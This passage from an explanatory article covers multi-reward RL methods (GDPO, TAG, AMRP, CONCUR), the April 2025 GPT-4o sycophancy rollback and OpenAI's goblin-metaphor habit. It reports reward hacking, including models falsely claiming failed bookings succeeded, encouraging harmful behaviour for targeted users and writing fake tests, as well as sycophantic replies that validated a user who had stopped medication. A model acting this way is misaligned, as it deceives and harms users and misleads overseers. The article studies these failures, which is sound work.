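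The failure can therefore fairly be called over-weighting if "weight" means effective weight. A lower coefficient often helps, but nobody has found a value that is safe across models and problems. Researchers have responded by changing how training combines the rewards.

### Normalizing each reward separately

Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, calculates a separate advantage for each reward within the group and takes their weighted sum. It then rescales the sums across the training batch so that adding rewards does not enlarge the updates.

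In the earlier group of eight responses, one was correct but unformatted, and two were formatted but wrong. With equal weights, GRPO gives all three the same advantage, +1.29. GDPO normalizes each reward separately, which gives more credit for the rarer success. Because fewer responses were correct than had the right format, the correct answer gets +2.07 and the formatted wrong ones get +1.35, before the final rescaling.

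GDPO also stops the weight from cancelling, because it applies the weight after normalizing. In the group with no correct answers, a format weight of 0.1 gives the formatted answers +0.17 instead of +1.73. But when Liu and colleagues lowered the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5, length violations barely changed under GDPO either, so cancellation is not the only reason that moderate changes in weight have little effect.

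In training for tool use, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO over five runs. Its rate of correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, accuracy was 29.3% and the model never learned the required format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so without normalization the correctness reward may have outweighed the format reward.

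Models trained with GDPO lost less accuracy on AIME problems than models trained with GRPO, but some still got worse. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 63.7% before training, 54.6% after GRPO and 56.9% after GDPO. Some loss is understandable, because GDPO cut the share of answers longer than 4,000 tokens from 71.3% to 0.1%.

Normalizing each reward separately still gives easy and hard rewards equal weight. Li and colleagues tested a closely related method, MO-GRPO, which also normalizes each reward separately but doesn't rescale across the batch. Training collapsed for both models with both auxiliary rewards, and the trained models solved between 2.1% and 21.7% of the problems.

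### Rewarding format or brevity only when the answer is correct

A more direct approach is to give the easy reward only to responses that also earn the hard one. In Liu and colleagues' version, a response earns the length reward only if it is short enough and correct. H$^2$R likewise gave no process reward to wrong answers.

If the format reward works this way, the only correct answer in the group gets +2.65 and the seven wrong answers get −0.38, whatever their format. When all eight answers are wrong, the group provides no training signal, so it no longer reinforces formatted wrong answers.

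Adding this condition to the length reward raised the GDPO-trained 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it scored before training. The share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the 85.6% before training. Changing the length weight also had a more predictable effect, with the share of overlong answers rising steadily as Liu and colleagues lowered the weight from 1 to 0.25.

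Li and colleagues' trust-anchored gating (TAG) uses the same idea. With one main reward $R_P$ and one auxiliary reward $R_A$, each either 0 or 1, the training reward is

$$R_{\text{TAG}}=R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=1$, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct but long answer earns 0.5, and a correct and short answer earns 1. In the two-strategy model, Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then converges on the main task for any positive $\lambda$, as long as the policy has some chance of completing it.

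Correct but long answers must still earn some reward. Li and colleagues also tried taking the lower of the correctness and length rewards, so that a response had to be both correct and short to earn anything. This gave the policy no reason to keep its long, correct solutions, and both models collapsed into nine-token guesses.

With TAG and the brevity reward, the two models solved 45.3% and 58.1% of the problems, 3 to 5 percentage points less than with the correctness reward alone, and their responses were 33% and 44% shorter. With TAG and the flawed reward for negative answers, they solved about as many problems as with the correctness reward alone. TAG also worked in programming, where Li and colleagues rewarded programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, too fast for any correct solution. When this reward and the correctness reward had equal weights, the smaller model solved none of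 the 185 held-out problems, and 98% of its programs exited almost immediately. With TAG it solved 33.5%, compared with 32.5% for the correctness reward alone.

TAG includes a test for developers who are unsure which reward to make the main one. They briefly train the starting model on each reward alone and choose the one that moves it least, measured by KL divergence per token. The reasoning is that exploiting a reward usually requires responses that the starting model almost never gives. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the auxiliary rewards moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did, so the test always selected correctness.

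A reward that the model already satisfies would also move it very little, so the test could choose a trivial one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement does not guarantee that a reward matches the true goal. Conditional rewards do not teach format on problems the policy cannot solve, which could slow learning in a model that has not yet mastered the format.

### Moving weight away from satisfied rewards

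Yuan and colleagues' method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), changes the weights during training. It keeps a running average $\mu_i$ of each reward, along with its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and its recent change $\Delta_i$, and calculates a priority for each reward:

$$U_i=\text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu-\mu_i)\big)\Big(1+\lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\Big)\,\text{softplus}(-k_p\Delta_i)$$

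Here $\bar\mu$ is the average of the $\mu_i$, and $\text{softplus}(x)=\log(1+e^x)$ keeps the result positive. The first factor is large for a reward that lags behind the others, the second for one that varies a lot, and the third for one that has stopped improving or is falling. AMRP then rescales the priorities so that the weights average 1.

Suppose the accuracy reward averages 0.1, the format and length rewards each average 0.95, and none of these averages is changing. If all three rewards are either 0 or 1, Yuan and colleagues' settings for mathematics give accuracy a weight of about 2.87 and format and length about 0.07 each. With these weights, a short, correctly formatted wrong answer gets a total reward of 0.13, while a correct answer of acceptable length in the wrong format gets 2.93.

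AMRP raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy from 55.9% to 60.7%, while training with equal weights lowered it to 37.5%. A simpler rule that gives more weight to lower-scoring rewards reached 43.5%. The format score was 70.2% instead of 94.4%, partly because long solutions to hard problems often reached the token limit before closing their tags.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The main results come from single runs, and the AIME test contains only 30 distinct problems. Changing AMRP's settings one at a time produced AIME accuracies from 20.0% to 33.3% and average accuracies from 54.5% to 60.7%. Every setting beat equal weights by a wide margin, but the worst one left the model slightly less accurate than before training.

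AMRP also uses GRPO's normalization, which cancels the format weight when a group has no correct answers. In such a group, a weight of 0.07 has the same effect as a weight of 1. AMRP helps by shifting the balance toward accuracy while the policy still solves some problems, so fewer groups end up with no correct answers.

AMRP also cannot distinguish a difficult reward from a bad one. In Li and colleagues' experiments, fewer than 1% of the Qwen models' answers were negative before training, so AMRP would probably treat their reward for negative answers as a neglected objective and give it a high weight. Yuan and colleagues warn that their method does not check whether the rewards are valid.

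### Making auxiliary scores follow correctness

When every answer in a group is correct, tiny differences in an auxiliary reward can decide the update. Conditional rewards do not solve this problem, which also affects R1's language reward. Leng and colleagues give the example of eight correct answers, one with a slightly lower length score than the rest. Under GDPO, that answer's combined score before rescaling is −2.47, even if the difference is only 0.01. In a group with four correct answers that earn the full length reward and four wrong answers that earn none, each wrong answer gets −1.87, so the policy can be penalized more for a few extra words than for a mistake.

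Their method, CONCUR, starts from rewards with a condition already attached, so that a failing response cannot earn more from an auxiliary reward than from the main one. It then adjusts the auxiliary scores in each group:

1. It normalizes each reward separately, as GDPO does.
2. It finds the responses with the highest possible main reward and gives them all the average of their auxiliary scores.
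3. It sorts the responses by main reward. Wherever a better response has a lower auxiliary score than a worse one, it replaces the scores that are out of order with their average.
4. It adds the rewards at their original weights and rescales the sums across the batch.

Suppose four programs pass 50%, 70%, 100% and 100% of their tests, and their normalized length scores are 0, −1.22, 1.22 and 0. The second step gives both fully correct programs their average score, 0.61. The program that passes 50% still scores higher than the one that passes 70%, so the third step gives both of them their average, −0.61. The length reward now scores the fully correct programs above the others, but it no longer favors the program that passes 50% over the one that passes 70%, or the shorter correct program over the longer one. The result is a projection, the set of scores closest to the originals that satisfies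 both rules.

Across 15 benchmarks, CONCUR averaged more than four points higher than GDPO for each of the three models that Leng and colleagues trained. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the mathematics score rose from 41.3 to 48.8 and the writing score from 62.3 to 68.6. CONCUR's overall average was also higher than the averages from training without the auxiliary rewards or with their weights halved. However, removing the auxiliary rewards gave OLMo-3-7B better mathematics and programming scores than CONCUR did.

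The writing results are less certain because the model that judged the benchmarks had also supplied rewards during training. Under a second judge, the gains over GDPO were smaller, and on OLMo-3-7B five of the seven other methods that Leng and colleagues tested scored higher than CONCUR. All the experiments used the same mixture of four tasks.

TAG rewards a correct answer more when it is short, which shortened solutions by a third or more. In mathematics, CONCUR gives no extra credit to the shorter of two correct answers, and correct answers scored lower on length after training than before. A developer who needs brief solutions has reason to prefer TAG, while one who mainly wants accurate mathematics has more reason to choose CONCUR.

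## GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal, April 2025

Advice about a business plan or a quarrel can't be checked against an answer key, as mathematics can, so developers of chat assistants are tempted to rely on users' ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on such ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was so sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear, that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

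### From release to rollback

OpenAI updates ChatGPT's models by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them in one model. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and data freshness, among others. The feedback came from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI describes it as an additional reward signal that is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

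The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) to limit the harm quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published a short statement on Tuesday and a detailed account on Friday, May 2.

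Some of the responses were silly, but others were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a reported case in which a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

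### How an added reward weakens an old one

OpenAI believes the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. A primary reward can lose influence even if nobody lowers its weight.

Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The primary reward gives a candid response 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. A second model estimates the chance of a thumbs-up as 0.4 for the candid response and 0.7 for the flattering one. The developer adds this estimate with a weight of 0.5 and leaves the primary weight at 1. The candid response still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05.

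Suppose the developer also improves the model's memory, so the flattering response can mention the user's past successes. Its chance of a thumbs-up rises to 0.9, and it overtakes the candid response. The last column uses the earlier formula for the exact maximum of a KL-penalized objective, with a penalty coefficient of 0.1.

| Changes made | Candid | Flattering | Odds of flattery, relative to the reference model |
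|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.14 times |
| Memory only | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.14 times |
| Thumbs reward only | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.61 times |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.65 times |

The primary reward favors the candid response by 0.2 in every row. That response stays ahead after either change alone, so a developer who tested the changes separately could approve both without foreseeing their combined effect. The thumbs reward alone makes flattery more than four times as likely, but a developer would see this only by measuring flattery.

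Researchers at Meta varied the weight of a similar reward in a controlled experiment (Han, Chen et al., 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). They trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a response with a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and giving the heart reward a different weight in each. They tested each version with live users on at least a million prompts.

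| Weight of heart reward | Helpfulness as a share of total weight | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 64% | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 54% | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each reward scored its own set of prompts, as DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness and safety reward models did. Helpfulness still got worse as the heart reward's weight increased, even though the helpfulness reward's weight stayed the same. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions trained with the heart reward.

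The model learned to say goodbye because users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, which made messages containing "bye" in the training data twice as likely as average to receive one. At a weight of 0.3, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition at 0.1 and considered that version a reasonable balance. In their experience, trying several weights was an effective way to limit the damage, which is more encouraging than most results for length and format rewards.

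### What each check measured

OpenAI put the April update through several kinds of checks before releasing it:

- **Offline evaluations** run a model on fixed sets of prompts that cover mathematics, programming, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but OpenAI later concluded that these tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.
- **Safety evaluations** can block a launch. They mostly concerned harm by malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. A model that praises an honest user's bad plan could pass most of them.
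- **A/B tests** give different versions to different users and compare the results. The small group who tried the update seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers** talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Some reported that it felt slightly off.

None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations measured sycophancy, although avoiding it was part of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance but had not made that research part of the launch process.

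OpenAI's account and later reporting differ on how clear the experts' warning was. According to OpenAI, testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a more specific warning. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate model, known internally as HH, too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

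OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against favorable metrics. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as the wrong call.

### Why the A/B test shared the reward's flaw

An A/B test scored by user approval can show whether training increased approval, but not whether the responses deserved it. Suppose users approve of 60% of a candid model's responses and 66% of a flattering model's. The flattering model scores higher on both an approval-based reward and the A/B test. Adding a million more users would give a more precise estimate of the six-point difference, but wouldn't show that flattery caused it.

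Gao and colleagues could detect overoptimization because their gold model used a different standard from the proxy. An approval-based A/B test measures nearly the same thing as an approval-based reward. It can reveal that a reward model predicts users' reactions badly, but accurate prediction does not prevent overoptimization. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, predicted and actual rates of heart reactions correlated at 0.95. Yet the version with the most heart reactions in the live test was also the least helpful, and the only one with visible reward hacking.

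OpenAI's A/B tests also recorded side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. These measures add little protection against flattery if people also prefer it and come back for it.

The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports on a study in *Science* with 2,405 participants, led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky. Participants consistently preferred sycophantic models, yet a single interaction with one made them up to 28% less willing to apologize or repair a conflict. The harmful responses would therefore have received higher approval scores.

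Passing several checks is more reassuring than passing one only if the checks don't all miss the same problems. Two independent checks that each miss a problem 20% of the time will both miss it 4% of the time. If a shared flaw makes them always miss it together, both will miss it 20% of the time. OpenAI's user metrics shared a bias toward approval, and most of its other tests did not measure sycophancy. The expert testers were the main check that applied a different standard, but OpenAI gave their impressions less weight than the metrics.

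### How much the thumbs reward explains

OpenAI confirmed that the update added a reward based on thumbs ratings, that the model became noticeably more sycophantic, and that the update was released without a test for sycophancy. OpenAI did not say how much of the change the new reward caused. It called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each of the update's changes "may have played a part".

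An ablation would help settle the question. OpenAI could retrain the model without the thumbs reward, keep everything else the same, and measure sycophancy in both versions. Because the three changes may have interacted, it would also need to test combinations of them, of which there are eight. OpenAI has published neither such a comparison nor the reward weights.

Memory and the system message may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Georgetown Law cites Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If so, some of the behavior came from instructions rather than training.

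Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, which was released in late March and known as GG, was also sycophantic. A reward introduced in April cannot explain that earlier sycophancy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained of "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and programming.

It is also unclear whether the use of thumbs ratings was new. OpenAI's April 29 statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes them as a regular part of how the company teaches its models, while the May 2 account presents them as an additional reward introduced by the update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, such as to select training examples. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) read the later account as describing a first use, which surprised him because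 OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for years.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined HH and found that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. This explanation is more definite than the one OpenAI gave publicly, and it strengthens the case against the user-feedback signal. However, it describes an internal conclusion and includes no measurements that outsiders could check.

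Research on ordinary preference data makes the explanation plausible. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that, in human comparisons collected by Anthropic, agreement with a user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred. But the effect was modest. No single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about six percentage points, and the preference model also rewarded truthful responses.

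But training on preferences does not always make a model much more sycophantic. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) compared an open model's feedback on 100 poems that users claimed to like or dislike, before and after reinforcement learning with the reward model Starling-RM. Sycophancy rose only slightly. The effect depends on the reward, so OpenAI's claim that its primary reward had restrained sycophancy is credible even if that reward was also based on human judgments.

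### OpenAI's changes and its critics

In its first statement, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It later promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality and honesty, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

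A longer time horizon could help if users come to regret advice they liked at first. But if OpenAI measured satisfaction by whether users came back, the new signal would have favored HH. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more heart reactions on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, so retention may reward some of the same behavior as hearts do.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some experts were astonished that OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. Three months after the incident, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification. Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

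### When only a few users reward bad behavior

The April update failed publicly because its flattery was obvious to so many people. An experiment published five months earlier suggests that training on user feedback can also produce failures that most users never see. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs ratings from simulated users, repeating the cycle of conversation, rating and training several times. The training method, KTO, learns from single responses marked good or bad, so it can use these ratings without pairing them.

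In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, and the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted encouragement for harmful behavior such as drug use, and the model learned to provide it.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the second scenario reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from clues about their character and continued to give everyone else appropriate advice. An average approval score would hide this pattern. Standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks did not reveal it either, as the model's scores were no different from those before training.

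The attempted remedies had mixed results. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful stopped the false claims about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

The researchers used language models to simulate the users and chose scenarios in which they expected manipulation to be rewarded. The experiment shows what a model can learn from this kind of reward, but not how often it would learn it from real users. It also suggests that the sycophancy evaluations OpenAI promised could miss behavior directed at a small group unless they include conversations with people like those in the group.

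### User feedback in later OpenAI models

When training GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main non-reasoning model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were less common with GPT-5, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

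These A/B tests corrected a central weakness of the April launch by measuring sycophancy directly instead of inferring quality from approval. However, the system card's account of sycophancy does not explain how OpenAI checked the scores against human judgment. If similar graders supplied both the training reward and the test results, some of the measured improvement may reflect sycophancy that those graders miss. A study involving the City University of New York and King's College London, cited in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, offers some outside support for the improvement. It found a later version, GPT-5.2, substantially safer than GPT-4o. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o.

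OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes an evaluation for emotional reliance that the company introduced in October 2025. Emotional reliance was one of the research topics OpenAI had left out of its launch process in April.

OpenAI did not promise in either of its 2025 statements to stop training on thumbs ratings. It also continuously trains GPT-5's router, which decides which model answers a request, on how often users prefer a response, when they switch models, and measured correctness. Commercial pressure continued too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

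Rewarding a model for avoiding sycophancy addressed a fault that OpenAI already knew about, but it did not prevent frequent mentions of goblins, which OpenAI later traced to a reward for a particular personality.

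## The goblin habit in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

ChatGPT users can choose a personality, and until March 2026 the options included one called Nerdy. To train this style, OpenAI used a reward that also happened to favor metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. From GPT-5.1 onward, its models used these metaphors increasingly often, even with people who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on April 29, explains how the company traced the habit to the reward. The consequences were much milder than those of GPT-4o's sycophancy a year earlier, but OpenAI published better evidence about the cause.

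### From a verbal tic to an investigation

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

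OpenAI did not find the 175% rise especially alarming at the time. OpenAI has published only relative changes, so outsiders cannot tell how often a typical user saw a goblin. A rise of 175% could mean going from 4 mentions per million responses to 11, or from 4 per hundred to 11. With GPT-5.4, the increase was large enough for users and employees to notice, and OpenAI investigated again.

### Finding the responsible reward

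The investigators first looked for where in ChatGPT's traffic the habit was most common. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as a response from the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a habit picked up from the internet would have been spread more evenly.

This narrowed the search but did not identify a cause. The Nerdy personality uses a system prompt that instructs the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension", which could produce some mentions of goblins without any special reward. Because mentions kept rising from one model to the next, OpenAI suspected that training had amplified the effect.

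To test this, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither word. Without this matching, a reward for playfulness would appear to favor goblins simply because requests for fantasy stories invite both goblins and a playful style.

Suppose the policy answers a programming question eight times and two of the answers blame a gremlin. The average scores might look like this:

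| Reward term | With "gremlin" | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 0.70 | 0.71 | −0.01 |
| Personality | 0.85 | 0.70 | +0.15 |

A difference on one question could be chance. If the personality term consistently gives higher scores to responses with creature words over thousands of questions, and the other terms do not, it is the likely source of the habit. The comparison requires no retraining and takes little extra compute, because reinforcement learning often samples several responses to each task anyway.

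In OpenAI's audit, the reward for the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. It scored responses with creature words higher than those without in 76.2% of the datasets. There must have been at least 21 datasets, because no smaller number gives that percentage. If each of 21 datasets were equally likely to lean either way, 16 or more would favor the creature words only about 1.3% of the time. This overstates the evidence somewhat if the datasets overlap or if OpenAI singled out the most suspicious of many reward terms.

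The 76.2% figure counts datasets and does not measure effect size, so a dataset with an average difference of 0.02 counts as much as one with a difference of 0.37. If training reached the exact maximum of a KL-penalized objective with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the smaller difference would multiply the odds of a creature metaphor by 1.2 and the larger one by about 40. OpenAI writes that it gave "particularly high rewards" for these metaphors, but it has not published the scores.

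Even when answers are matched by task, those that mention gremlins may be more playful throughout, so the higher reward could come from the rest of the text. OpenAI could check by replacing "gremlin" with "bug" in the same answer and scoring it again. A lower score would mean that the word itself was raising the reward.

### How the habit spread to other personalities

OpenAI applied the personality reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model uses the same parameters under every prompt. During training, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins with and without the Nerdy prompt, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

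Goblin mentions can rise by the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt and still be concentrated in the Nerdy personality, because the starting rates differ. If mentions went from 1% to 10% of responses with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it, both rates would have grown tenfold, but almost all the additional mentions would appear under the prompt.

If both rates grew by the same proportion, the ratio between them would also stay constant, which does not match what users saw. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives the figures from OpenAI's chart comparing goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2.

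| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Decreased |

Mentions became about 40 times as common under the Nerdy personality but only 1.6 times as common under the default one. These production figures compare two releases in real conversations, while the training measurement follows samples during training. OpenAI does not explain why the released models differ from the training samples. The production figures suggest the habit spread most to styles resembling the rewarded one, and they are weaker evidence of a general spread than the training measurement.

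OpenAI also describes a second route, through training data. Developers often reuse a model's own responses as examples for later supervised fine-tuning. Once the reward has made goblins more common, some of those examples mention them. The model learns to imitate the examples, including their verbal tics, so the habit can outlast the reward that started it.

OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics of the same kind. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a list of creature names alone would not have separated the habit from normal usage.

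### Why GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. A large drop was likely even though the model had not changed, because the personality's prompt had been responsible for two thirds of the mentions. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favored creature words and filtered out training examples that contained them.

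These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. This is the clearest sign that retiring a prompt does not undo what a model has learned, although OpenAI has not shown how much of the increase came from the reused data.

When employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the habit, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in a prompt that OpenAI published on GitHub. PC Gamer called it a band-aid. That is fair for GPT-5.5, because an instruction doesn't change the model's parameters. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for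 users who like the goblins.

The published prompt led amateurs to test the models shortly before OpenAI gave its explanation. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes the comparison site Arena, which reported that its traffic also showed the rise in creature words. The post also describes a test that put short questions to five GPT models, ten times each. When asked without a system prompt for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times out of ten and GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. GPT-5.5 also mentioned no goblins when asked about fantasy and adventure. The post takes these results as evidence that human-feedback training was not the cause.

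These tests could easily have missed the habit. If a model mentions goblins in one response out of a hundred, ten samples will contain no goblins about 90% of the time. The habit also consisted of unprompted metaphors, which can't appear in one-word answers. One commenter on the post, who had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humor, reported that it mentioned goblins every other turn.

### A later experiment on the spread

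In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated why some habits appear only under the prompt used in training while others spread to other prompts. They had a small model answer thousands of varied requests, mentioning a goblin every time, then fine-tuned two open models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on the answers. Each training run used a different system prompt, one of which was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

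How far the habit spread depended on the prompt. Before fine-tuning, the researchers averaged the model's internal activations over 10,000 texts for each prompt and measured how far this average was from the average with no system prompt. Across goblins and three other behaviors, prompts farther from the no-prompt average tended to confine the learned behavior more. The correlation was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.59 for the larger one.

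Earlier training made an even bigger difference. The researchers trained the goblin habit under several persona prompts, with and without an earlier round of goblin training under the default prompt. The table shows how often responses mentioned a goblin.

| Goblin training | Under the persona prompt used in training | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Default prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
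| Default prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training under a persona prompt alone barely changed how often the model mentioned goblins under other prompts. When the model had first been trained to mention goblins under the default prompt, the same persona training raised mentions under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. This suggests how OpenAI's two routes could have reinforced each other. Once reused responses had put goblins into the model's ordinary training data, the effect of a personality reward in a later run may have spread to other prompts much more than it would have in a model without the habit.

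That is still a hypothesis about OpenAI's models. Zhao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on examples that all mentioned goblins, while OpenAI's reward applied to metaphors the policy produced only occasionally. Their models are also probably far smaller than GPT-5.4.

They also tested a KL penalty as a remedy. It keeps the model's responses under the default prompt close to the starting model's while training continues under another prompt. When they trained the goblin habit under "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% in the smaller model and from 50.5% to 6.1% in the larger one. Mentions under the training prompt rose slightly.

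The penalty also worked in reinforcement learning on a programming task that the policy could pass by supplying its own fake test. Ordinary GRPO raised accuracy under the training prompt from 38.0% to 45.4%, but 49.8% of responses combined an incorrect solution with the fake test. With the penalty, accuracy was 44.2% and such responses fell to 0.2%. An ordinary KL penalty also eliminated the cheating, but accuracy reached only 40.7%. The accuracy gap between the two penalties is uncertain because accuracy varied by several points across the three runs of each method.

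Such a penalty would have helped OpenAI only if the starting model did not already have the goblin habit. The penalty preserves the starting model's behavior under the default prompt, including any habit that earlier fine-tuning had introduced.

### Over-weighting or a flaw in the reward

The goblin habit could have come from a personality reward that was weighted too heavily or from one that measured the wrong thing. Suppose the reward has weight $w$ and gives a response $u$ more points when it includes a creature metaphor, so the metaphor adds $wu$ to the total reward. Halving either number halves this incentive, but halving $w$ also halves the reward for the nerdy style that OpenAI wanted. Reducing $u$ to zero removes the incentive without weakening the reward for that style.

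OpenAI's audit found that a reward term $u$ favored particular words, which points to a flaw in what the reward measured. OpenAI has not published the term's weight $w$, so there is no direct evidence that it was too high, though the effective weight was clearly large enough for the preference to change the model's writing. A smaller weight might have made the habit too rare to notice, but the flaw would have remained, and longer training could still have exploited it.

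A flaw of this kind can reduce a model's ability as well as affect its style. When Wang and colleagues deliberately gave a judge a preference for certain words, the reward kept rising while a version of the score without that bias stalled or fell. A model trained with the biased judge scored 27.3 on a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for one trained without the bias. OpenAI reports no such loss of ability from the goblins, so it is not clear that its models reached overoptimization in the strict sense.

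The reward may also have been reasonable for each individual response. OpenAI says a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, and the metaphors became tiresome through repetition. A reward that scores one response at a time cannot account for thousands of other responses using the same joke. Even if it scored each response well, it could still produce this habit unless training also measured variety across responses.

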